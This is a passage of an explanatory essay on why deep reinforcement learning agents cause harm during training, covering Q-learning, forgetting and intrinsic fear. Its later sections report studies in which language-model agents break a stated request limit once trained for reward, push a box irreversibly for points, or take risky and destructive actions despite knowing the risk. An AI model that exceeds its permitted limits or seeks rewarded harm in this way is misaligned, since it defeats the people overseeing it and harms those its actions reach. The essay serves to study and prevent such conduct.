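# Why it matters that deep reinforcement learning agents cause harm while training

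## Learning by trial and error, and the argument in brief

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent tries an action, its environment changes, it receives a number as reward, and it adjusts, all without being shown the right action. Deep RL does this with neural networks, which let an agent work from raw input such as the pixels of a camera image. The field became famous through games and has since spread to robotics, communication networks and language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers all three.

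An agent that starts with no knowledge has to take some bad actions to find out that they are bad. These errors are harmless in a video game, but in a car, a power grid or a networked computer they can injure people or cause irreversible damage, and they happen before the agent is any good at its task. Researchers call the problem of avoiding such harmful errors *safe exploration*, where exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they lead to.

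### A delivery robot

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels from a depot across a campus to people's doors. Ten times a second it reads its sensors and picks an action: speed up, brake, turn left or turn right. The *state* is its situation at that moment, including its position, speed and whatever is in front of it. The *reward* is 1 when a parcel arrives and 0 at every other step. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule.

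One run from the depot is an *episode*. It ends when the robot delivers the parcel or something else stops it, such as a fall from a kerb. Somebody then carries the robot back to the depot and stands it upright, which is called the *reset*. Episodes need not involve anything physical. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot conversation, whose length depends on what both the chatbot and the user do.

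What the robot tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the robot gains by reaching it sooner. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the robot looks. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and a penalty for falling down a flight of stairs five seconds away would enter the sum at roughly 8 percent of its size.

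The standard mathematical description of all this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of five things, (S, A, T, R, γ):

| Symbol | Meaning | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of possible states | every combination of position, speed and surroundings |
| A | the set of actions | speed up, brake, turn left, turn right |
| T | the transition function: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | how likely it is that braking on wet leaves ends in a skid |
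| R | the reward function: the expected reward for action a in state s | 1 for the move that completes a delivery, otherwise 0 |
| γ | the discount factor | 0.99 |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. In a typical RL problem, the agent starts without knowing T (how actions change the state) or R (the reward), and observes rewards and consequences only as they occur. Not knowing T matters for safety because T contains every fact about what is dangerous, including which slopes tip the robot over, how a cyclist moves and what happens in the road. Even if the designers changed R so that a collision gave a reward of −10, the robot would receive that reward only after it had collided with something.

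### How the learning works

Q-learning, one of the two main families of method, works with estimates. Q(s, a) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After every step the algorithm moves the old estimate towards the reward it has just seen plus its own estimate of what comes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

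The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, and η (eta) sets the size of the correction at each step. Murphy works through a tiny corridor with γ = 0.9 and η = 1, which we can picture as three paving stones in front of a door. All estimates start at 0. After the first delivery, moving forward from the last stone has a value of 1. On the next trip the value for the middle stone becomes 0.9, and on the trip after that the value for the first stone becomes 0.81. The robot's estimates therefore spread backwards from things that have already happened to it, and the estimate for any action it has never tried is still 0.

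A table with one row per state is impractical when the state is a camera image. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes the last four screen images and outputs one estimate per action. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Because similar images produce similar estimates, the agent can cope with screens it has never seen. To make the agent explore, Mnih and colleagues used the *ε-greedy* (epsilon-greedy) rule, under which it acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there for the remaining nine million. At that final setting, the delivery robot would take about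 one random action every second while next to traffic.

A DQN stores each experience in a *replay buffer* as a record of the form (state, action, reward, next state). Every update uses a random handful of these records instead of taking experiences in the order they arrive. This lets the DQN use one experience in many updates and breaks up long runs of nearly identical frames. Mnih and colleagues also worried about a feedback loop. If the best action at present is to go left, nearly all the newest data will come from the left-hand side, and learning from those data alone can get stuck or go wildly wrong. Mixing in older experience dampens the loop. But the buffer is finite, and theirs kept only the most recent million frames, overwriting the oldest whether they showed an empty corridor or a crash.

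Policy-gradient methods, the other main family, adjust the policy directly. The network gives each action a probability and the robot draws its action from those probabilities. In REINFORCE, the simplest version, the robot completes an episode, and the algorithm then goes back over it and computes for each action the return G that followed. It changes the network's weights θ (theta) in the direction

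G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ points towards the weights that would make this action more probable. (The full formula also discounts later steps.) A high return therefore strengthens the actions that came before it. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the typical return from that state, so that an action gains only if things went better than usual. Returns vary a lot between episodes, and learning can be slow as a result. In their basic form these methods also learn only from the current policy's own experience and then throw it away, so they have no replay buffer at all. Exploration comes from the randomness of the policy: an action with a probability of one in ten thousand will still turn up sooner or later in a run of millions of steps.

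### Why games came first

Both families need an enormous amount of experience, and games provide it. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the research from backgammon and chess to the Atari results of 2013 and then to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years.

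Losing a life in an Atari game harms no one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers do not care if their agents die millions of times while learning to master a game. The emulator, the program that imitates the old console, starts a new game at once, and nothing needs repair. Attempts are also quick. The 10 million frames on which Mnih and colleagues trained each agent amount to about 46 hours of play at the console's normal speed, and a computer can run through them faster.

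The delivery robot has none of these advantages. Saunders and colleagues mention 100 million steps as a length of training that no human could watch over. A run that long would keep the robot on the pavement for almost four months without a break, not counting the time people would spend picking it up. Better algorithms can shorten this, but the early part of training, when the policy is at its worst, would still take place among people.

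### Safe at the end and safe along the way

"A safe robot" can mean one whose finished policy behaves well, or one that did little harm while it was learning, which is *training-time safety*. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues (2017) ask for agents that respect safety constraints "not only during normal operation, but also during the initial learning period".

Suppose two teams train the same robot and arrive at the same policy, which then makes a thousand test deliveries without touching anyone. During training, one team's robot knocked down forty people and the other's knocked down none. Testing the finished policy would not reveal this difference. Conversely, if a minder grabs the robot before every collision and the reward doesn't reflect these interventions, training is harmless but the robot may never learn to stop by itself.

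*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) recommends reporting three numbers: how well the final policy does its task, how well it keeps within its safety limits, and the average *cost* over all of training. Cost is a number, separate from reward, that records harm at each step. The paper insists that the average cover everything the agent did during training, not only separate test runs. This seems right, because a collision during learning does as much harm as one afterwards.

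Harm during training is also a different problem from the better-known one of designers giving an agent the wrong goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, and places safe exploration among the cases in which the goal may be entirely correct. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Even a flawless reward function would punish that only after it had happened.

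### The argument

The argument is mainly about *catastrophes*, which are outcomes that the designers think the agent should never, or almost never, cause, even while learning. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a car, which may drive too slowly during training but must not hit a pedestrian. A *danger state* is a state from which a catastrophe can follow within a few steps.

1. An agent without prior knowledge of a danger must meet it in order to learn of it.
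2. A deep RL agent may forget the danger and meet it again.
3. Outside games, some of the resulting harm is real and nobody can undo it.
4. Developers cannot keep training wholly inside a simulator (a program that imitates the world) or a sandbox (a real computing environment fenced off from other systems).

Conclusion: a safe final policy is not enough, and developers must also limit the agent's exposure to danger during training.

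If agents never forgot, the argument would still hold in a weaker form. An agent would have to meet each kind of danger only once or a few times, which might be acceptable if the result were scratched paint but would still be unacceptable if a child were hit. Because agents do forget, they have to keep meeting the same dangers. These encounters, first or repeated, matter because the harm can be irreversible. If a robot could undo every fall, falling would only slow its training.

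The first premise depends heavily on the phrase "without prior knowledge". Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. An agent with the equivalent of the book can learn about a danger without encountering it. Saunders and colleagues likewise limit their version of the claim to *model-free* agents, which do not learn a model of how the environment responds to their actions. Q-learning and REINFORCE are both model-free.

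In practice, the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Ray and colleagues described training mostly or entirely in simulation as the normal practice in 2019, and a developer who is content with that practice needs a reason to change it. They predicted that simulators would prove too crude for problems that centre on people or on very complex systems, and that training would move into the real world. Even there, ordinary engineering can sometimes prevent harm. In its announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe exploration, OpenAI describes a factory robot arm that flails at random when training begins and could hit somebody. A barrier around the arm would prevent this, but a barrier wouldn't work for a robot that has to drive up to people's front doors.

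The argument took shape between 2016 and 2017. Amodei and colleagues contrasted the mild consequences of mistakes in Atari with a real world that can destroy or trap an agent, and thought that some exploration there would probably always be necessary. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues added the point about forgetting in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018; first version 2016). Saunders and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument, including the claim that for many tasks nobody can simulate human beings accurately. The experiments were much more limited than these claims, using Atari games and small control problems in which the researchers stipulated which outcomes would count as catastrophes.

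## Meeting a danger for the first time

The argument assumes that an agent with no prior knowledge of a danger must encounter it to learn of it. This is almost true by definition for a Q-learning agent, because its initial value estimates are unrelated to what its actions do. How often the agent then encounters the danger depends on how it explores.

### Exploration rules that ignore danger

Under the ε-greedy rule, an agent picks its random actions evenly from everything it can do, so when a delivery robot at the edge of a kerb acts at random, it is as likely to turn into the road as to brake. Even if the robot learned long ago that turning into the road is disastrous, with four actions and ε = 0.1 it will still do so by chance at one step in forty.

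*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses optimism instead of randomness. Its agent keeps a model of its environment in which every untried action gives the maximum possible reward, and it follows the best plan according to that model. Either the plan is good, or it soon leads the agent to try something new and learn from it. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this method achieves near-optimal reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem. But because the agent assumes the maximum reward for every untried action, it makes no exception for dangerous ones, such as stepping off a roof.

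One bad experience doesn't put the agent off, either. After the first try it records the reward it received, but its model still has the action leading to an imaginary state where everything pays the maximum. Only after K₁ tries does the agent replace this fiction with what it has observed. K₁ is the larger of two terms, usually this one:

K₁ ≈ (4 · N · T · Rmax / ε)³

N is the number of states, T is roughly the number of steps a good policy needs to reach its average reward, Rmax is the maximum reward, and ε here is the error the designers will tolerate. For a toy world with 37 states, a T of 13 and a tolerated error of a tenth of Rmax, the formula gives about seven trillion tries of each action in each state. That is a worst-case figure used for the proof. If actions always had the same effect, a single try of each would be enough, but the agent would still have to try the lethal ones.

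Brafman and Tennenholtz explain what their guarantee requires by imagining a state in which one action is right and failing to take it leads somewhere very bad. A learner without prior knowledge cannot conclude that the right action is good until it has tried the others and compared the results, so it can learn to behave well only in states that it can visit many times. They therefore consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which every state can be reached from every other. A robot that breaks by driving down a flight of stairs cannot return to the top to try another action.

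Curiosity-driven agents, which earn extra reward for seeing something new, have a similar weakness. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that such an agent learns to avoid dying in a video game only because restarting the level is "boring" to it. If a crash were something new to see, the same reward would presumably encourage the agent to crash.

### Walking along a cliff

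We can put numbers on this with *Cliff Walking*, a standard teaching example that Gymnasium's developers adapted from a textbook by Sutton and Barto. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for a step into the cliff, which also puts it back at the start.

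Suppose the agent already knows the shortest path, which is one step up, eleven to the right along the edge and one down. It still explores with ε = 0.1. A random draw picks each of the four actions equally often, so any particular wrong move has a probability of 0.1/4 = 0.025 per step. On this path there are 11 cells where one move is fatal: the start, where the cliff lies to the right, and the ten cells directly above the cliff. Ignoring detours, the chance of at least one fall on the way across is

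1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.24

or about 120 falls in 500 attempts. In Gymnasium's version the agent has to try again after each fall until it reaches the goal, which brings the total for 500 completed crossings to about 160.

These falls happen because the agent sometimes acts at random, and they would happen even if its estimates for all eleven fatal moves were accurate. Q-learning doesn't correct for this, since its estimates assume the best action at every later step, and an agent that acted that way would be safe on the edge. A related algorithm, Sarsa, updates its estimates with the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, and it learns to keep away from the cliff. Walking one row higher takes two extra steps and reduces the chance of a fall to about 3 percent, assuming the agent climbs straight back after a slip. Lowering ε to 0.01 on the edge path has about the same effect,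 but the agent then explores a tenth as much.

A complete beginner may meet the same danger once or many times, depending on how well it generalises. If all its estimates start at 0 and every step brings a negative reward, any untried action looks better than any it has tried. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table will therefore step off the cliff separately from each of the eleven cells beside it, if it reaches them all, because a fall from one cell doesn't change its estimates for the others. A neural network can do better, since it might generalise from one stretch of cliff to another.

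### When the agent explores with a plan

Amodei and colleagues criticize ε-greedy and R-max for doing nothing to avoid dangerous situations. They add that more sophisticated methods could do more harm than random moves because they stick to one exploratory policy for a long time.

The cliff shows why this is plausible. An agent two rows above the cliff falls only if it slips downward twice in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,600 at any given moment. Ten slips in a row have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶. Random moves are therefore dangerous mainly when the hazard is a step or two away, and the delivery robot will practically never cross a lawn and drive into a pond by accident. An agent that sets out to explore the far side of the lawn, however, gets there on its first attempt. Researchers want this kind of exploration because rewards can also be many steps away. It's hard to see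 how a method could reach distant rewards without also reaching distant dangers, unless it had some way to tell them apart.

Language-model agents explore in large, coherent steps because a single action can be a whole command typed into a computer. In the experiments in *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), the agents could run commands that delete files or drop a database. A robot moving at random would take a long time to do equivalent damage.

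Engineers usually address this problem by programming an override. Amodei and colleagues describe a helicopter that automatically gains altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground, regardless of what its policy would have done. They think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubt that anyone could list every way an agent might damage a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. They would prefer agents that can predict which actions are dangerous.

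### The book about tigers

An agent could learn about a danger secondhand, which is how people learn about most deadly things. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) observes that humans and animals learn to avoid many permanently damaging states without ever experiencing them. An artificial agent might get such knowledge from demonstrations or from a learned model of the world. A language model already has such knowledge from the text it was trained on.

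There is now direct evidence that prior knowledge helps. In one of the environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot on an island must reach a goal without entering the water, because it isn't waterproof. The environment was designed in 2017 with conventional RL agents in mind, and it continually gives the agent its distance from the nearest water. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four large language models only the grid as text, the symbol for the agent and the list of possible moves, with no mention of a goal, a reward or a hazard. Without any training on the task, the models averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 points, where the maximum is roughly 45. The models may have seen these well-known grids in their training data, which is one reason Çağatan and Zhao withheld the descriptions. Still, a tabular RL agent that started with no knowledge would have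 had to walk into the water repeatedly to learn to do as well, and these models did not need to.

It fails less clearly elsewhere in the same experiments, where all four models had negative average scores in a grid with lava that changes between episodes. GPT-5-mini, for example, identified the lava but still moved up into it because it misjudged its own position as being in line with the safe gap.

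Prior knowledge also helps only with hazards an agent can recognize. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a grid with an "item" worth 5 points on the direct path to the goal. Picking it up makes 90 percent of the agent's later moves random, but the description doesn't mention this, and the models couldn't have learned it from anything they had read. With a fixed prompt and no feedback, both models picked up the item in every final test episode.

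In the main version of the experiment, the model received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step. Its weights never changed, but after every three episodes it rewrote a short list of rules for itself, and it carried only this list forward. Across five grids, it usually found safe behaviour within 5 to 15 episodes. That is very few by RL standards, and it suggests that background knowledge can help a model learn much more from each encounter. But the model had to take some dangerous steps to receive any warnings. An agent must still encounter an unlabelled hazard to learn that it is dangerous, though it may need only a handful of encounters instead of thousands.

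### Harm from ignorance and harm that pays

Gallego also ran the experiment without warnings, so that the model could reflect only on its reward. In the grid with the disabling item, both models still learned to walk around the item, because it ruined the rest of the episode and lowered the score. In another grid, the agent could push a box irreversibly into a corner for 45 points or take a safe detour for 43. There the models kept pushing the box, and one wrote itself a rule never to move away from the goal's direction.

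The disabling item is a case of *harm from ignorance*, where the agent loses reward by causing the harm but hasn't learned this yet. The box is a case of *rewarded harm*, where causing the harm earns more reward than avoiding it. Experience tends to correct harm from ignorance, and so does reading about the danger. Experience of the reward makes rewarded harm worse, because the agent learns that the harmful action earns more.

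Harm that comes from ignorance can be hard to separate in practice from harm that the reward encourages. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the island grid. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, since reaching either one ends the episode. The reward then reinforced the mistake, because dying quickly incurred fewer step penalties than wandering. At 14 billion parameters, one training run reached a near-perfect score, but the others didn't reliably do so.

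A language model that can describe a danger may also fail to act on that knowledge, even when nobody is training it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky with simulated tools. When asked whether the action was risky, given an abstract description of the case, models answered yes more than 98 percent of the time. When placed in the same situations just before the risky step, they acted safely in at most 25.6 percent of cases. The true gap is probably smaller, because a model that answered yes to everything would have passed the knowledge test perfectly, and the researchers had selected situations in which some agent had already gone wrong. The models were also mostly from 2024. But telling the agents to be careful raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe action from 18.3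 to 55.2 percent, so it had at least some relevant knowledge that it wasn't using.

### Training an agent that knows the rule

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested how Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, behaves when it has been told a rule but can earn more reward by breaking it. In one set of tasks, the agent has to complete computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service keeps answering after the agent reaches the limit. Shen used a program to verify that every task could be completed within the limit, and that some run that broke the limit would earn more reward than any run that kept to it. The reward measured useful work accurately and omitted only whether the agent had permission.

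Shen trained two copies of the model with GRPO, one on the task reward alone and the other on the same reward minus a fixed penalty of 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the run. The table compares both with the untrained model on 24 tasks not used in training, with two attempts at each.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
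| Attempts that broke it and earned more than any permitted run could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Useful work under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Useful work when the limit was raised | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt under the tight limit, so none of them had to break the rule to do so. Training on task reward improved the model's work, as the last row shows, but it also taught the model to exceed the request limit. An evaluator who looked only at the amount of work done would have seen only improvement. The penalty did not make the model trained with it too cautious, since that model used the extra requests when Shen raised the limit and did nearly as much work as the one trained without the penalty.

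In a separate comparison, Shen picked out nine tasks on which the untrained model had kept to the limit in all 36 attempts. After training on task reward, the model broke it in 32 of 36. This suggests that training did more than strengthen a bad habit, even though the untrained model had already broken the limit in a quarter of its attempts in the earlier test. When only a quarter of the training tasks were tempting, the rate of profitable violations was much lower at first but reached 97.9 percent after 128 updates.

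These results come from a small model in artificial workflows with rules that a program can check. Shen says that stronger models may start out safer and that nobody has tested whether the effect of training grows or shrinks with model size. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be given a rule and learn to break it anyway. The tiger argument is therefore incomplete, because it explains how an agent could avoid a danger it has reason to avoid but doesn't address dangers that its reward gives it reason to seek.

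This could be seen as a problem of badly chosen reward, which Amodei and colleagues treat separately from safe exploration, and which can be solved by fixing the reward. In theory, Shen's penalty does this whenever it exceeds the gain from cheating. If the best honest run is worth 0.7 and the best dishonest one 0.9, any penalty above 0.2 makes honesty the better policy. But somebody must first think of the rule and build a reliable check for it. The penalty also works better as prevention than as repair. When Shen added it to the training of a model that had already learned to overspend, the model still broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for a copy that continued training on task reward alone.

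An agent learns from a penalty only by incurring it. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so if no attempt in a group breaks the rule, the penalty is zero for all of them and changes nothing. Li and Shi's method relies on some attempts early in training taking the bad action and others not, so that the agent can learn from the difference. In their tests on command-line tasks, penalising destructive actions reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while the success rate stayed about the same, and very low. They ran these tests in closed-off environments, where deleting a database harms no one. But the agents they have in mind make real telephone calls on a customer's behalf, and an agent trained on such calls would have to ring some people who have asked to be left alone in order to learn not to.

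## Forgetting a danger and meeting it again

An agent that has met a danger and learned to avoid it can later forget what it learned. *Catastrophic forgetting* is a neural network's loss of what it learned earlier when it trains on new data that no longer contain it. "Catastrophic" describes how thorough the loss can be, even when what the network forgets is harmless. An agent that forgets a catastrophe may have to cause another to relearn the danger. Lipton and colleagues call this a Sisyphean curse, after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder up a hill forever because it always rolls back down.

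### How success leads to forgetting

Suppose the delivery robot learns by Q-learning and has a replay buffer of one million records. At ten steps a second, the buffer covers the robot's last 28 hours of driving. In its first days the robot often drives off kerbs, so the buffer holds many falls. Training on them gives "drive forward at the edge" a low value, and the robot starts to brake at kerbs.

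From then on, the agent adds no new falls to the buffer. Each new record shows an uneventful stretch of pavement and overwrites an older record. When only 200 of the million records are falls, about one in 160 updates includes a fall, since each update draws 32 records at random. Twenty-eight hours after the last fall, the buffer contains no falls.

Meanwhile the network keeps changing. It uses the same weights for every state, so an update that improves its estimate for open pavement also shifts its estimate for kerbs. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses the term *churn* for these unintended changes to the network's outputs for states outside the training batch. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) that in a typical set-up, such as a DQN playing Atari games, a handful of updates changes the preferred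 action in a large fraction of states.

While the buffer still contains falls, some updates bring the estimate for driving forward at the kerb back down. Once the falls are gone, no updates do this, so the estimate drifts and may well rise, because driving forward is a good idea almost everywhere else the robot goes. If it ever exceeds the estimate for braking, the robot drives off the kerb. New falls then enter the buffer, the estimate drops, and the cycle starts again.

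Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn may be useful as a hidden form of exploration, and that the random moves of the ε-greedy rule matter less than people thought. This is bad for safety because a developer can't stop the agent from exploring just by setting ε to zero.

A larger buffer only delays the problem. Even if the robot kept every record and sampled evenly from all of them, the share of falls would keep shrinking. After 100 million steps, 200 falls would make up only two records per million. The problem is worse for basic policy-gradient methods, which have no buffer.

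A table of values doesn't forget in this way. Each update changes only one entry, so the low value for "drive forward at the edge" would stay the same unless the robot tried that action again. But a table doesn't generalise, which is why the tabular agent on the cliff had to fall from each cell separately. A network needs fewer falls at the start because what it learns about one kerb carries over to others, but what it learns about pavements also carries over to kerbs, and this makes it forget the danger.

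A larger penalty for falling makes the estimate start lower, so it may take longer to drift back up, but the penalty exists only in the records of falls and disappears when they do. In two Atari games, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty higher than the agent's best possible score, by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so that causing a catastrophe would never be worthwhile. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but the rate of catastrophes did not appear to be falling to zero. In a third game, Space Invaders, they couldn't set such a penalty because their version of DQN cut every reward to +1 or −1.

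### A hill that should be easy

Lipton and colleagues built a game called *Adventure Seeker* to show the problem in a very simple form. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The state is a single number s, which is 0 at the left edge and 1 at the right edge, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and the new position is

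s′ = s + 0.01a + noise

where the noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The reward on each turn is s, so standing higher pays more. If the player goes past either edge, it falls off and the episode ends, which counts as a catastrophe. The game has no separate penalty for falling, but a player that falls loses everything it could have earned afterwards.

The player can solve the game by moving right when s is below some threshold and left when s is above it. At s = 0.97, moving right causes a fall about 2.3 percent of the time, and moving left causes one about once in 30,000 times. The player doesn't need to go nearly that far right. If it turns back at 0.9, it collects about 0.9 points per turn, and a rough calculation suggests it will fall less than once in a hundred million turns.

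A DQN with one hidden layer of 128 units quickly learns a good policy and stops falling. As training continues, it collapses into always moving right, wherever it is on the hill. The shape of the reward explains why it moves right. While the agent plays well, it learns from its experience that higher is better. It could learn that this stops being true at the edge only by falling, which it no longer does.

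In many real tasks, the reward keeps rising until disaster strikes. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber whose customers prefer a closer shave, and a vehicle that gets more reward for travelling faster. In both cases, the agent learns from ordinary experience to move closer to the danger.

They found similar behaviour in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation) and earns 1 point for each step that the pole stays up. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the screen. A perfect policy would never fail, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures per step, so its total failures kept growing for as long as it trained.

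### Intrinsic fear

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues gave the agent a second network with its own permanent examples of danger, a method they call *intrinsic fear*.

When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last few states before it into a *danger buffer* and the episode's earlier states into a *safe buffer*. The *fear radius* is the number of states that count as dangerous. The second network, the *fear model* F, learns to tell the two kinds of state apart from training batches that are half danger states, labelled 1, and half safe states, labelled 0. Its output F(s), a number between 0 and 1, estimates how likely a catastrophe is within the fear radius.

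The danger buffer fixes the weakness of the ordinary replay buffer in two ways. First, new experience never pushes old examples out of it, and because catastrophes are rare, it stays small enough to keep. Second, danger states always make up half of the fear model's training data, even if the agent hasn't been near a catastrophe for a million steps.

The agent itself is still a DQN, but it trains towards a different target:

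y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The first two terms are the usual ones (Lipton and colleagues leave out the discount factor here). The last term subtracts the fear model's estimate for the new state, multiplied by the *fear factor* λ (lambda). If the step ends the episode, the target is r − λ. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, so a new state with a probability of 0.5 under F lowers the target by 20, while the best possible reward for a turn is 1. The algorithm raised λ from 0 to 40 over the first 1,000 steps because training was less stable when large fear factors applied from the start.

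With a fear radius of five steps, every intrinsic-fear agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a larger radius, because with a short one some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model warned of danger for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a gradual signal that things were getting worse. Lipton and colleagues then set the radius to 20.

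They also tried a simpler remedy, making the ordinary DQN replay catastrophes more often. It did no better than the unmodified DQN, which is surprising if the only problem is that catastrophes have disappeared from the training data. One possible explanation is that the record of a fall directly corrects only the estimate for the final move, whereas the fear model marks a whole zone around the edge. But other causes are also possible, especially since researchers already knew that Q-learning with neural networks can oscillate or diverge.

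#### What fear costs

Subtracting fear changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so it might make the agent too timid to do its job. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose that every reward is between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. (This ε has nothing to do with random exploration.) Write η(π) for the average reward per step of policy π, π* for the best policy without fear and π̃ for the best policy with fear. Then

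η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

Adding the fear penalty lowers the score of π*, the best policy without it, by at most λε, because the penalty is at most λ and applies at most a fraction ε of the time. The new policy π̃ is the best with the penalty, so it scores at least as well as π* when both are penalized. Removing the penalty can only raise π̃'s score, so π̃ then scores at most λε below π*. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the agent loses at most 0.04 of a possible 1 per step.

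The guarantee is useful only if good policies rarely go near danger. At ε = 0.025, still with λ = 40, the possible loss is 1, which is the whole range of rewards, so the theorem gives no useful bound. A delivery robot with a fear radius of 20 steps would count every state within two seconds of a possible collision as dangerous. If it has to cross roads to reach people's doors, it could easily spend more than 2.5 percent of its time in such states.

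A real fear model also makes mistakes, and a second theorem shows that the harm from them shrinks as the number N of training examples grows. But the bound on the model's error is roughly 3,200 times the model's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a classifier is, divided by N. Even for a simple model with a VC dimension of 100, the bound guarantees nothing below 320,000 examples. An agent that works as intended will never collect that many danger states, so in practice the case for intrinsic fear rests on the experiments.

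#### Results on Atari games

Later experiments used three Atari games, with every lost life counting as a catastrophe, a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of only 0.5. In Asteroids, where the player's ship shoots rocks and must avoid colliding with them, the intrinsic-fear agent scored higher than the DQN and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, a chicken scores only when it gets across a busy road. The DQN never scored within the time allowed, but the intrinsic-fear agent soon learned to cross.

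The result was different in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, scores points by shooting fish, must not touch them, and has to surface for oxygen. The intrinsic-fear agent scored much higher than the DQN but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent had found a style of play in which risking a life was worth the points. If so, these deaths are rewarded harm, and remembering the danger perfectly would not prevent them. A larger fear factor might, though by the theorem above it would also allow a larger loss of reward.

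#### Fear comes after the first catastrophe

The danger buffer starts out empty, so the fear model can't recognise a danger until the agent has had at least one catastrophe of that kind or a similar one. Someone must also be able to identify it afterwards as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear therefore addresses repeated catastrophes but not first ones. In Cart-Pole, an agent might need to fail in all four ways before it feared all of them.

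*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* tries to remove this limit by giving the agent examples from outside, in the form of a few short image sequences that show a situation leading to death. A memory network compares what the agent sees with these sequences and subtracts reward when they look alike. In a simulated walk where a fatal step ends the episode without any penalty, the agent learned to avoid such steps. Some settings of the threshold at which fear sets in produced behaviour that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders. The method works only for dangers that somebody already knows about and can show.

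### Testing whether forgetting is the cause

A trained agent might repeat a catastrophe because it has forgotten the danger or because its policy is partly random. Saunders and colleagues separated these explanations in Pong, where they defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe.

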